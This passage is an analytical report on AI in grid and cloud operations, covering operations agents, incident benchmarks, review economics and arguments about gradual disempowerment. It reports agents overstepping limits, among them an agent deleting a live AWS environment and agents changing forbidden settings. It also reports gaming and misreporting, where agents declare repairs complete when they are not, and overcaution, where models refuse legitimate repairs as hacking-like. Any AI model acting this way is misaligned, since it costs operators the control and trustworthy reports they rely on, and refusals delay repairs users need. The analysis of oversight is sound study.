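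Grid operators use AI mainly for forecasting. ERCOT manages about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasting tools already in service. One predicts the charge left in the grid's batteries and the other predicts the demand of large flexible users, both from two hours to a week ahead. ERCOT is also developing a tool to detect errors in market prices, because its hand-written checks could leave some errors unnoticed for more than six months. None of these tools controls a power station, although a bad forecast could still lead an operator to make a bad decision. ERCOT lists advice from language models during emergencies as a future possibility, but warns that such models lack safety guardrails and have had little training on power systems. It also warns that few of its own staff are ready to develop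 machine-learning tools.

Learned models could also help operators study what would happen if equipment failed. A grid with 10,000 important components has 10,000 possible single failures and about 50 million possible pairs. Solving the physics for all of them would take too long, so ERCOT limits its real-time studies. A learned model can estimate the outcomes much faster. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory claimed that his team's models can make some grid studies up to a thousand times faster. The trade magazine POWER reported his claim in its coverage of the grid projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 under its Genesis Mission, a national AI research programme.

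A learned model's fast answer may still be physically impossible. Google DeepMind reports that, on a related grid problem, AlphaEvolve raised the share of a neural network's solutions that were workable from 14% to over 88%, which still leaves up to 12% unusable as they stand. It is sensible to have the learned model flag suspicious cases and then solve those with the full physics. The most dangerous error would then be wrongly marking a case as harmless, because no one would look at it again.

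AI could also sort alarms, which operators need when a fault spreads, as the North American blackout of 2003 showed. AZoM, a science news site, describes a 2026 project in which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing AI tools for this in the laboratory's control-room facility. Todd Hay, a researcher at the laboratory, argues that people need this help because data centres can change their demand faster than humans can respond. Data centres can do this within tens of milliseconds, and a group of them in Virginia suddenly dropped off the grid in 2024. But a human operator couldn't react that quickly even with better advice. Automatic protection has to handle the first moments, and AI triage could be useful in the minutes afterwards, when operators are working out what happened.

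People still make some decisions. In the United States and much of Canada, North American Electric Reliability Corporation standards require operators who run the transmission grid in real time to hold a certificate. These operators can take a line out of service, order a power station to change its output, or disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid.

A Siemens Energy project in the Genesis programme would bring AI closer to those decisions. According to POWER, the system will propose which switches to open or close to relieve overloaded lines, and rank the proposals by risk, technical limits and the operators' preferences. An operator will review every proposal before any switch is changed, which puts the system near level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. One aim of the first phase is to show that operators will accept the recommendations. Acceptance is a weak test unless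 the researchers include some bad recommendations and count how many the operators reject.

### RAND's simulation of AI across a grid

AI could bring random behaviour into grid systems that engineers designed to be predictable, according to an opinion article in the trade publication RTO Insider. A simulation from RAND, a US research organisation, illustrates one way this might do damage. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) models a grid on which more and more "operators" use AI. These operators are companies that generate power or, in the case of load aggregators, supply it to groups of consumers.

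Each company chooses how much power to produce or take. Its payoff is its own profit minus a penalty for any gap between total supply and total demand. At each step, the simulation picks one company at random and lets it choose again, unless a simulated network fault has cut it off. The probability that it chooses a particular amount *a* is proportional to

exp(*T* × payoff from *a*)

A higher *T* makes the company more likely to choose the best option, but a bad choice always remains possible.

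In the main experiment, companies with AI could consider every possible amount, while the others could consider only amounts close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level of adoption, from one to twelve AI-enabled companies of each type. The grid's score was the companies' total benefits minus their costs and the penalty for imbalance. The best possible score was close to zero.

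With only a few AI-enabled companies, the score rose and stayed high, ending at about −15,000 on average. As their number increased, the score rose faster, but more runs later fell towards about −4.5 million, a level from which recovery was very difficult. The paper is unclear about how many AI-enabled companies it takes for the results to become unstable. It describes six of each type as fairly stable but refers to a graph of the results for three.

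In the proposed mechanism, companies with few options steady the grid because their bad choices change the supply only slightly. Suppose a generator without AI is producing 100 MW and can consider only 95 to 105 MW. A bad choice changes the supply by at most 5 MW, which the next company can easily make up for. If a generator with AI can consider anything from 0 to 200 MW, an unlucky choice could remove 100 MW at once, and the next company may be unable to cover the gap or may make a bad choice of its own. RAND's own summary for general readers instead describes companies without AI struggling to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, which nothing in the model represents.

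In the main experiment, "AI" means having more options without being any better at choosing between them. The researchers also tested AI that let companies act more often, lose contact less often or choose the best option more reliably, and none of these caused a similar decline. A real system would probably offer both more options and better choices, which should make large mistakes rarer. The researchers also rebuilt the earlier model they built on, in which every company can consider every option, and many of those runs fell to the same low level. This suggests that a wide choice combined with occasional random errors causes the decline, whether or not AI is involved. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and the model leaves out overloaded lines and spreading failures.

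The simulation doesn't show that any particular AI tool is harmful. In another study that RAND describes, researchers modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling in commercial buildings cut average electricity costs by about 10% and more than doubled the grid's energy reserves.

Tapia and colleagues also tried limiting the AI-enabled companies to small changes. This prevented the collapse, but the score settled at about −970,000, far below the −15,000 the grid reached with only a few AI-enabled companies. They suggest a looser limit might do better. They also recommend human oversight, but their model has no human overseer, so they did not test whether oversight would help.

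## Language-model agents as operators of cloud systems

A cap on the size of each change, like the one Tapia and colleagues tried, works when every action is measured in megawatts. An operations agent issues commands, and the command that restarts a program may differ by one word from the command that deletes it. Companies therefore restrict these agents mainly through permissions.

Without agents, site reliability engineers do this work. They keep online services running and take turns being on call for alarms. A service may consist of dozens of programs spread over many machines. A fault in one program often appears first as errors in another, so much of the job is working out where a problem started.

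### One incident, from alarm to diagnosis

Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, sends its users' requests to models from several companies. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team that runs this service uses an agent built on Kiro itself to investigate alarms.

An alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because one model's answers were stalling partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program started an agent to handle it. The agent begins with an index of 107 playbooks, which are written instructions for particular situations, and opens only those that match the ticket. Loading them all would fill the agent's working memory with instructions for unrelated alarms.

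A drop in availability can mean a capacity shortage, an attack, a bug in a new release or an alarm that is too sensitive. Each would leave different evidence. Errors from a bad release should begin when the release went out, while errors from a capacity shortage should rise and fall with traffic. The agent searches logs and metrics for this evidence, using each result to choose the next query. When a judgement is unclear, it puts the question to models from three companies and collects more evidence if their answers differ.

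The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. It attributed the stalls to either a bug or a change in capacity, confirmed that customers had noticed the problem, and recommended a next step. It linked each claim to the query behind it. The on-call engineer read this and typed a one-sentence instruction. A bug and a capacity change need different repairs, so the engineer still had to determine which had caused the stalls, although Somarouthu writes that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis.

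An investigation a week earlier shows more clearly what the agent adds. An alarm suggested that a new model was short of capacity everywhere. The service runs in separate copies called cells, and the agent matched errors to the cells that had handled the requests. Two cells accounted for 96.5% of the errors and the other cells had none, presumably because the agent could not match the rest. This pattern did not fit a general shortage. The agent then checked whether the cells had unequal quotas, which led to a hidden bug in another system that the service depends on. An engineer could have done the same work, but probably not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts.

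Links to the queries that the agent ran make its diagnosis easier to check, but they don't cover anything it failed to query. An engineer who suspects that the agent missed something has to investigate separately, perhaps in the middle of the night, with a plausible explanation already on the screen.

### What the agents may not do

Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. This is a poor measure of how much control the agent has, which depends on what the other 3.1% can do. In an investigation with 200 calls, about six would change something, and a single call can delete a system.

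The Kiro agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts. The team does not let it close tickets, change their severity, hold administrator rights or deploy a fix that nobody has reviewed. The rule about severity guards against the same danger that a badly ranked alarm poses, since people usually respond more slowly to an incident marked as minor.

The agent drafts repairs, including changes to alarm thresholds, and a person must review each draft. Threshold changes deserve especially careful review because a bad one could hide the next fault. The agent's memory also needs watching, because the system adds each engineer's correction to every later session, and a wrong correction would affect them all. Somarouthu admits that the software that collects these corrections once accepted whatever text was pending.

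Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes instructions for customers who want agents to prepare repairs as well. One agent proposes a remedy. Another, Kiro, then runs unattended and edits the application's code or the template that describes its infrastructure. Kiro can write files and run commands, but it works on a copy of the code. It submits the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that people can read line by line, and the deployment system applies the change only after a developer approves it.

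NVIDIA (2026) describes a group of agents that help run its own AI clusters, with separate agents for failed jobs, hardware, monitoring and other areas. A summary at the top of the post, written by one of the company's language models, lists "read-only investigation to build trust" among the lessons learned and adds that engineers can review the evidence before they act. But a diagram in the post shows the agents running commands to resolve problems, so they evidently do more than read. NVIDIA seems to restrict the agents mainly through their tools. Each tool server offers only a short list of approved operations, and a sandbox (software that confines a program) blocks the rest. On clusters shared by several customers, the permissions also keep one customer's agent away from the others' data.

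Elsewhere, the most common arrangement is still for a person to approve actions beforehand. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* reports a May 2026 survey in which the analyst Bob Laliberte asked 330 IT professionals how they used AI to run networks. About 60% had AI recommend changes that a person then triggered, and 28.5% allowed autonomous actions, compared with about 20% in most of his earlier surveys. Trust or the time needed to validate the technology was the biggest barrier to autonomy for 59.7% of respondents.

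### The AWS outage of December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December after engineers let Kiro make changes to a live system. According to people familiar with the incident, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment. The interruption affected a tool that customers in part of mainland China use to examine their cloud spending. It was far smaller than the AWS outage of October 2025, which began with a fault in conventional automation.

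Engineers often repair a cloud server by deleting it and building an identical one from a written description they keep, instead of working out what went wrong. This is quick and safe if the server holds nothing unique, but it is a bad choice for an environment that takes 13 hours to restore.

AWS normally required a second person to approve such a change. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer using it, with the same permissions, and that the change went ahead without a second approval.

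Amazon disputed this account and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same interruption. It also pointed out that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. Afterwards the company added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

The two accounts are compatible. Misconfigured access allowed the agent to delete the environment, and the newspaper's report explains why it did so. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, whatever the agent concluded. But its reply doesn't show that an engineer with the same access would have made the same choice, and outsiders can't judge that without the log of the agent's session. Peer review restores the missing approval, but it will catch a similar mistake only if the reviewer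 knows how long the environment would take to rebuild.

A reviewer could also approve two changes that are each reasonable but conflict with each other. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents working on one virtual machine, a software-defined computer that a customer rents. Agent A's task is to delete the machine permanently, and agent B's is to replace it by deleting and recreating it. If B deletes the machine first, A's command fails, but A keeps retrying and deletes the replacement as soon as B has built it. If A deletes the machine first, B finds it missing and builds a new one, which defeats A's purpose.

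The result depends on timing, and neither agent's error message mentions the other agent. Engineers avoid such collisions by coordinating with colleagues and reserving times for risky changes. Li and colleagues propose software that would sit between the agents and the cloud, lock a resource while one agent changes it, and notify the other agent of the conflict. The Kiro team already has a simple shared record that prevents one kind of problem, ten agents reporting the same incident ten times.

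### Tests of single repairs

Researchers test an operations agent by breaking a working copy of a cloud application and having the agent fix it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 such problems. The agent first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model marks against a nine-question checklist. It then attempts a repair, and software checks whether the fault has gone and the system is healthy.

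Clark and colleagues tested three agents with models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Depending on the combination of agent and model, the agents correctly diagnosed 38.1–72.6% of the problems and repaired 40.4–78.5%. Since the best repair rate is higher than the best diagnosis rate, at least one agent probably repaired some faults that it had not correctly diagnosed. Such repairs help users immediately, but they leave engineers with less information for preventing a recurrence.

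The agents did well on faults in the application and much worse on some others, with differences of up to 40%. One difficult problem involves a program that gives up on each request after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. This causes no trouble until a brief slowdown pushes requests past that limit. Then 3,000 requests a second can turn into more than 90,000 attempts, which keep the system too busy to answer even after the slowdown ends. An agent looking for a broken component may find only healthy ones with too much traffic.

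A system can also look healthy for a minute and then fail again. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies a stricter test to 20 tasks, which run on an online shop, a business-management program and a chat system modelled on Slack. An agent has one hour and narrow permissions. After it says it has finished, traffic continues for three minutes while software measures speed and errors. The software also restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent has not damaged data or changed a forbidden setting.

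Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on ten models at every available reasoning level. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest level, passed 64.3% of its trials. Across all levels, Astra averaged 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54% and the two weakest models averaged 26%. Each task was tried only three times at each level, so the order of the leaders is uncertain. The models also occasionally refused to work because a repair resembled hacking. Retrying usually solved this, but a refusal during a real outage would delay the repair.

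The agents seldom struggled to find a useful action, and took their first correct one after a median of 3.3 minutes. They carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but 672 of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent made no forbidden change but stopped before the system had recovered, for example while a backlog of requests was still clearing or while the fault's earlier damage remained. In nearly all the others, it broke a safety rule, often by making an unnecessary extra change. In 38 trials, the agent corrected the limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

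On tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the solution in 595 trials. They declared the repair complete in 549 of these trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed. An engineer should therefore not accept an agent's word that a repair is complete, and the Kiro team's refusal to let its agent close tickets looks sensible.

More reasoning helped little. Among the eight models with five reasoning levels, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest. That difference is within the margin of error, and the cost more than doubled. An automatic check under real traffic before anyone closes the ticket would probably help more.

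Narrow permissions did not always stop the agents from making unauthorised changes either. In 448 failed trials, the agent changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change, and in more than half of these the setting was in a different part of the system from the fault. Operators can't easily remove this risk, because a tool that can change the right setting can often change others too.

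Two studies that Fu and colleagues cite found similar problems. In *Coding agents are guessing* (2026), Ji and colleagues gave coding agents incomplete instructions for operations work, and the agents went beyond the permitted actions in 55.8–67.8% of runs. A tired engineer working at night is likely to write incomplete instructions. In the R2Act study, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that 39.5–62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. An engineer who checks only the diagnosis could easily approve one of these actions.

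### Many faults at once

Faults in a real cloud system can overlap, and nobody tells the engineer how many there are. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces these conditions by injecting about 60 faults into a running application over an hour, followed by half an hour of observation. On average, about six faults are active at once, with peaks of 10 or 11. Every two minutes, software starts the agent, gives it the alert history and the agent's own notes, and stops it after at most 110 seconds. The researchers' software removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and the agent gets no credit for later repairs.

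The score is the average over all faults of

100 × (*a* + *ab* + *abc*) / 3

Here *a* is 1 if the agent correctly links the fault's alerts to an incident, *b* is 1 if it identifies the responsible service and the faulty code or setting, and *c* is 1 if it repairs the fault in time. Each is otherwise 0. Attempting a forbidden operation halves the score, though no agent did so. An agent that linked every fault to its alerts and did nothing more would score 33.3.

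The table gives five of the results. The last column shows the amount of slow or failed traffic as a percentage of the amount in a run where nobody intervened, so a figure above 100% means the method made the service worse.

| Method and model | Linked to alerts | Located | Repaired | Score | Bad service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 | 92.1% |
| Runbook, no language model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 | 111.0% |
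| OpsMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3% | 3.4% | 0% | 21.0 | 77.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 | 85.6% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 | 80.7% |

The winner, Keep-agent, groups alerts with fixed rules and calls a language model once per turn. The runner-up uses no language model. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, which it did three times.

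The scores may be a poor guide to what users would experience. Runbook had the second-best score but left users with more bad service than if it had done nothing. OpsMem completed no repair that counted, yet it reduced bad service more than any other method. Each figure averages only three runs, one per application, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The time limits also explain part of the low repair rate, because a fault that lasts four minutes gives the agent only about two turns. Tian and colleagues chose this pace to stress the agents and do not present it as a typical hour. One agent that repaired no faults from start to finish in the marathon handled 16.7% when a run had only five faults, although other conditions also differed.

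Tian and colleagues used only two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and kept each run below $8. They did not use GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the leaders on Incident-Arena, so the score of 41.3 is not evidence of what the best current models could do with more time and money.

As faults accumulated, an agent using Kimi K2.5 went from filing 3.9 incident reports per turn to 35.5, while its calls to read data rose only from 8.9 to 13.8. An engineer supervising it would have received about nine times as many reports at the busiest point of the shift, based on only about one and a half times as much evidence.

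### Are the agents better than engineers?

Agents probably investigate some incidents faster than people, though the direct evidence is thin. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* describes an incident in which the company's AI assistant found the cause in 8 minutes and the on-call engineer took 28. Grafana sells the assistant, and a single incident proves little. The cause was an AI-written database query that had passed automated tests and a thorough review. There is no human time to compare with the Kiro team's 13 minutes, but Somarouthu's point that nobody would have begun investigating by then is plausible, and an agent that starts at once can be useful even if it reasons no better than an engineer.

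People did far better than automated methods at repairs in the available comparison. In *DBA-Bench* (2026), Chen and colleagues introduced faults into live databases running PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the cases, against 17.9% for the best automated method. The comparison covers one specialised kind of work, which the administrators may have known unusually well. *DBA-Bench*, R2Act and the study by Ji and colleagues all date from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the gap may since have narrowed.

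There is therefore some evidence that AI outperforms people at searching logs quickly and at inconvenient hours, but none yet that it outperforms them at repairing live systems safely. Incident-Arena can't show whether agents do better than engineers because Fu and colleagues report no human score. Astra's 64.3% would look poor if experienced engineers passed 95% of the same tasks and impressive if they passed 50%. Testing engineers on those tasks with the same hour and the same permissions would show how they compare. Testing engineers working with an agent would be even more useful, since the Kiro team and NVIDIA use their agents that way.

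## Why operators hand over more control

A company may give an AI manager more to do if it can do just one job better or more cheaply than engineers, even if engineers are still better at others. Once the AI has that job, the company often finds reasons to remove the remaining human checks, and the plant can then change in ways that make those checks hard to restore.

### Better results and more decisions

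The most obvious reason to delegate is that the AI gets better results. According to AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, most decisions where competence matters will probably go to AI once it is much better than people at making them. Its example is driving, where human control may soon be a disadvantage and become rare. The advantage in cooling is smaller. The AI in the Luo experiment used 9–13% less energy than a well-tuned set of rules, a useful saving that would hardly put a competitor out of business.

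Part of such a saving can come from adjusting settings more often than a person would. A controller that adjusts a chiller plant every five minutes can follow changes in the cooling load, but it loses that advantage if each change has to wait an hour for approval. Google's operators asked for direct AI control partly because carrying out the AI's advice took so much work.

Operations agents add to the problem because one task can involve hundreds of small steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce actions and intermediate results faster than people can properly review them. Testing beforehand can't fully make up for this, since nobody can list every sequence of steps a flexible agent might take. In a mathematical model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), time pressure can make it impossible to do the work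 by hand or check it thoroughly, so even careful workers delegate more or check less.

An operator with too many proposals to review can hire more reviewers, slow the AI down or let some proposals through unchecked. Hiring costs money and slowing the AI down reduces the savings from using it, so the operator has to judge how much each review is worth.

### What a review is worth

Suppose an AI makes a harmful error in a share *p* of its actions, and each error costs *L*. A reviewer catches a share *q* of the errors, and each review costs *c*. Review saves money only if

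*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

The numbers in this example are invented. An error costs the operator $50,000, and the reviewer catches half of all errors. A review costs $20, for 15 minutes of work by an engineer paid $80 an hour. Review therefore costs the operator more than it saves once fewer than 1 in 1,250 of the actions reviewed are errors. But an error may also hurt other people, such as customers whose services fail, so suppose its full cost to society is $500,000.

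| Error rate | Benefit of a $20 review to the operator | Benefit of the same review to society |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | $50 | $500 |
| 1 in 1,250 | $20 | $200 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $5 | $50 |
| 1 in 12,500 | $2 | $20 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $0.50 | $5 |

At one error in 5,000, each review leaves the operator $15 worse off but society $30 better off. The interests of the operator and society conflict whenever the error rate is between 1 in 1,250 and 1 in 12,500, and an AI that keeps improving will pass through that range. If errors become rarer than that, society would also be better off without the review, so the model doesn't support keeping a person in the loop forever.

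The result depends as much on the reviewer as on the AI. People tend to become less vigilant when a machine is nearly always right, which lowers *q*. If *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, review stops being worthwhile once the AI's error rate drops to one in 250. A company could then justify ending review because its staff do it badly, even if better working conditions would have made the review worthwhile.

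The cost of human review also grows with the number of decisions. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 288 daily proposals in the Luo experiment would take 72 hours of work a day, or nine full shifts, and cost about $2.1 million a year. If the plant's electricity costs $1 million a year, a 10% saving is worth only $100,000 a year.

The model leaves out what a company learns from reviewing. To be 95% confident that errors are rarer than 1 in 1,250, the company needs about 3,750 actions in a row without an error, which takes 13 days at 288 actions a day. For 1 in 12,500, it needs 37,500 actions, which takes more than four months. Both figures assume that someone notices every error and that conditions stay the same. A company that stops reviewing after two weeks without errors in April knows little about how the AI will behave in August, when conditions may differ, and has given up one way to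 find out.

The model also treats each error separately, although one bad action can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a formula that allows for this. If *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, and *h* is the expected harm from one of them before errors spread, the average cost per action is

*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

where *β* measures how strongly errors spread. With no spreading, the cheapest policy is to review either everything or nothing. If *β* is 1.5 and *h* is 30% of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed and check the rest. The formula is conceptual and does not rest on estimates from real systems. Even within it, the reason to keep checking that last fifth is weak, because the average cost is about 0.73*c* with those checks and 0.75*c* without any.

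Choosing which actions to check should work better than this. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a code reviewer who re-checks a reliable module and then has less time for a fragile one. The staff of a chiller plant might review every decision to stop a chiller and ignore small changes in water temperature. This works only if they know beforehand which actions are dangerous, and the managers in the Luo experiment found it hard to write such limits down.

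### Competition and thinner margins

Competition makes it harder for a company to keep reviewing an AI's actions at a loss. Suppose two companies run identical cooling plants, each with an AI that makes one error in 5,000 actions. The company that keeps reviewing loses $15 on each of 288 daily actions, or about $1.6 million a year. A rival that doesn't review can spend that money on lower prices or more chips. Much of the harm the reviews prevent would have fallen on outsiders, so the company that reviews can't easily charge its customers for preventing it. The pressure is weaker if customers pay extra for reliability, or if reviewing costs little compared with the computing hardware, as it probably does in a large AI data centre.

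Companies also tend to use up the spare capacity that AI frees. A plant run by people and simple rules usually has some capacity in reserve to allow for mistakes. If an AI can safely run the plant closer to its limits, the owner can sell that reserve or fill it with more work. The plant then depends on the AI, because people and simple rules can't safely run it with such small margins.

Google has reduced its margins in this way for computing jobs. Each job has a limit on the memory and processor time it may use, and people tend to set the limit too high because a job that runs out of memory may crash. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that sets the limits using machine learning and hand-tuned rules. It reports that jobs under this system leave 23% of their limit unused, compared with 46% for jobs that people manage. At those rates, a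 job that uses 54 GB of memory would have a limit of 100 GB under manual management and about 70 GB under Autopilot. Autopilot also cut the number of jobs with severe memory shortages by a factor of ten, so the smaller margin was safer while the system worked.

By 2020, Autopilot managed jobs that accounted for more than 48% of the resources Google used across all its machines. These jobs would need about 43% more reserved capacity if Google returned them to manual limits with the old margins, and the machines might no longer have that capacity. Google could freeze the existing limits for a while, but they would become less accurate as the jobs changed.

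The same thing could happen with electricity. Imagine a site with a 100 MW grid connection that runs 75 MW of servers and needs 25 MW to cool them. An AI cuts the cooling power needed for each server by a quarter. At this point, switching off the AI would only raise the electricity bill. The owner then adds servers until the site runs 80 MW of them with 20 MW of cooling. If the AI now fails, cooling those servers under the old rules takes 26.7 MW, which puts the site 6.7 MW over its connection limit. The staff then have to shut down 5 MW of servers.

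The owner could avoid this dependence by using the extra 5 MW only for jobs that staff can pause at any time. But spare capacity looks like waste on an ordinary day, and Phaidra already promotes smaller cooling buffers as a way to free power for computing.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that pressures of this kind could eventually cause humanity to lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI seeks power. They observe that institutions serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives those people influence even between elections. If AI can do the work more cheaply, that influence shrinks. Companies that give up control then outcompete and replace those that insist on strict human oversight.

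A company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power, whereas an engineer needs years of training. Companies may also stop investing in people's skills as soon as they expect AI to take over. For example, an owner who thinks AI will run cooling plants within a few years has little reason to train new operators today. The resulting shortage of operators would make AI necessary even if it turned out worse than expected.

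Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, made an earlier version of the argument. Machine learning, in Christiano's view, will make it much easier to pursue goals that people can readily measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than the goals they really care about, such as less crime. Human reasoning slowly loses influence to systems that pursue the measurable goals, and there may be no single moment when people agree that something has gone wrong. States that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily. (Christiano also describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, but that is a separate claim.)

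Operators can measure a data centre's electricity use at any moment, but they usually learn whether the night shift can still run the plant by hand only when it has to. Training an AI to save energy does nothing to protect that skill, and an executive whose bonus depends on the electricity bill may not protect it either.

Evidence from data centres bears on whether competition leads operators to hand over control that they or the public would later want back. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a broader claim about civilisation, which this evidence can't settle.

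### The case against it

Critics reply that owners bear much of the cost of an outage. A cloud company whose service fails for a day loses revenue and customers, so its *L* may be closer to society's than in the invented figures. If the operator had to pay the full $500,000, it would keep reviewing until errors were rarer than 1 in 12,500. Insurers can also encourage it to keep reviewing by charging more for sites without trained staff. Regulators can require people to be present, much as North American grid operators must already be certified. A company can also reverse a bad decision to delegate, and a cooling plant usually still has its older controllers underneath the AI.

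Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. The scenarios show no meaningful opposition, whereas Jedlička expects people to organise and fight over AI, which could redirect its spread or reverse it. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* doubts that the loss of control is new, arguing that if most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a company to turn off a data centre, they already couldn't reliably make it happen. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that takes the risk seriously, lists another doubt, that advanced AI may help people solve the problem.

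A technician who no longer sets the water temperature has lost operational control, but the owner may have more control over the plant than before. Power would then have moved from staff to owners. That could be a serious problem, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

These replies are strongest when a single company has a visible fault. If many sites fail together, the damage to the public can far exceed what each owner pays. Higher liability does not by itself raise *q*, and a company can meet a legal requirement for a human reviewer by paying someone to approve everything. Political opposition is most likely when people can see what is happening. Neighbours notice a new data centre, but few would know that its operators had stopped reading the AI's proposals. Reversal is easy only while the plant still has its old margins and staff who can run it without the AI.

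### How fast permissions have changed

In software, companies have widened AI permissions within months. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes programs and runs commands, used to ask the user by default before every command or file change. In March 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview of a mode in which an automatic check replaces most of these requests. Anthropic opened the mode to all users in July and made it the default for individual and team plans in August, though large organisations still had to opt in. An October update announced the same default for most of Anthropic's other apps.

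Many Claude Code users had already turned off permission checks themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

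Anthropic also tested how well people review commands, in a study with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and the automatic check caught 89%. Testers stopped only six commands that the automatic check would have allowed. In the review model, *q* is therefore 0.136 for a person working alone, but only about 0.006 for a person added behind the automatic check. Whatever a review costs, errors would have to be about 24 times as common to justify human review behind the automatic check as to justify it without the check.

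This is a company's test of its own product. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so an engineer responsible for a live plant might do better. The agent and the check also come from the same company and may share blind spots, which a test using clearly dangerous commands would be unlikely to reveal. But the result suggests that companies may replace human review with another AI system rather than abolish it. Anthropic reports that its own check stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and from deleting training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

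Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest unattended runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean that people have stopped supervising. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single requests, which may mean they are saving their attention for larger decisions.

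Operators of physical equipment have been more cautious. Google took two years to go from using AI's advice on cooling to letting AI control it directly. The Uptime Institute's survey found owners and operators slightly less willing than a year earlier to let AI control equipment, whereas the network teams in Laliberte's survey had become more willing. Vendors describe rapid change. In TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*, a co-founder of Komodor, which sells operations agents, claims that its software resolves about 30% of cases by itself and only notifies a person.

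Autopilot's history also suggests that control passes to machines through deliberate effort, not just gradual drift. Rzadca and colleagues write that getting Google's teams to adopt the system took significant effort, even though it worked better than manual limits. Google showed its recommendations to teams that had not opted in and moved some categories of jobs to it automatically. A central decision of this kind, like a new default setting, can overcome the reluctance of many users at once.

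Some companies and engineers have kept or restored human checks. AWS added mandatory peer review after the outage in December 2025. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the automatic check blocks it three times in a row, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses the automatic mode for all his own code but returns to manual approval for work that affects other teams, where others would share the consequences of a mistake.

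These examples support the critics' claim that people can take back control, but AWS and the engineer gave up only some speed and convenience to do so. None of the examples involved a plant that had already used up its spare capacity, where taking back control could mean switching off customers' machines.

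## What happens to people who supervise automation

A company that wants to take a plant back from an AI manager also needs staff who can run it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation tends to make such people scarce.

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. They leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, along with watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails.
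2. Skills fade without use. A practised operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct.
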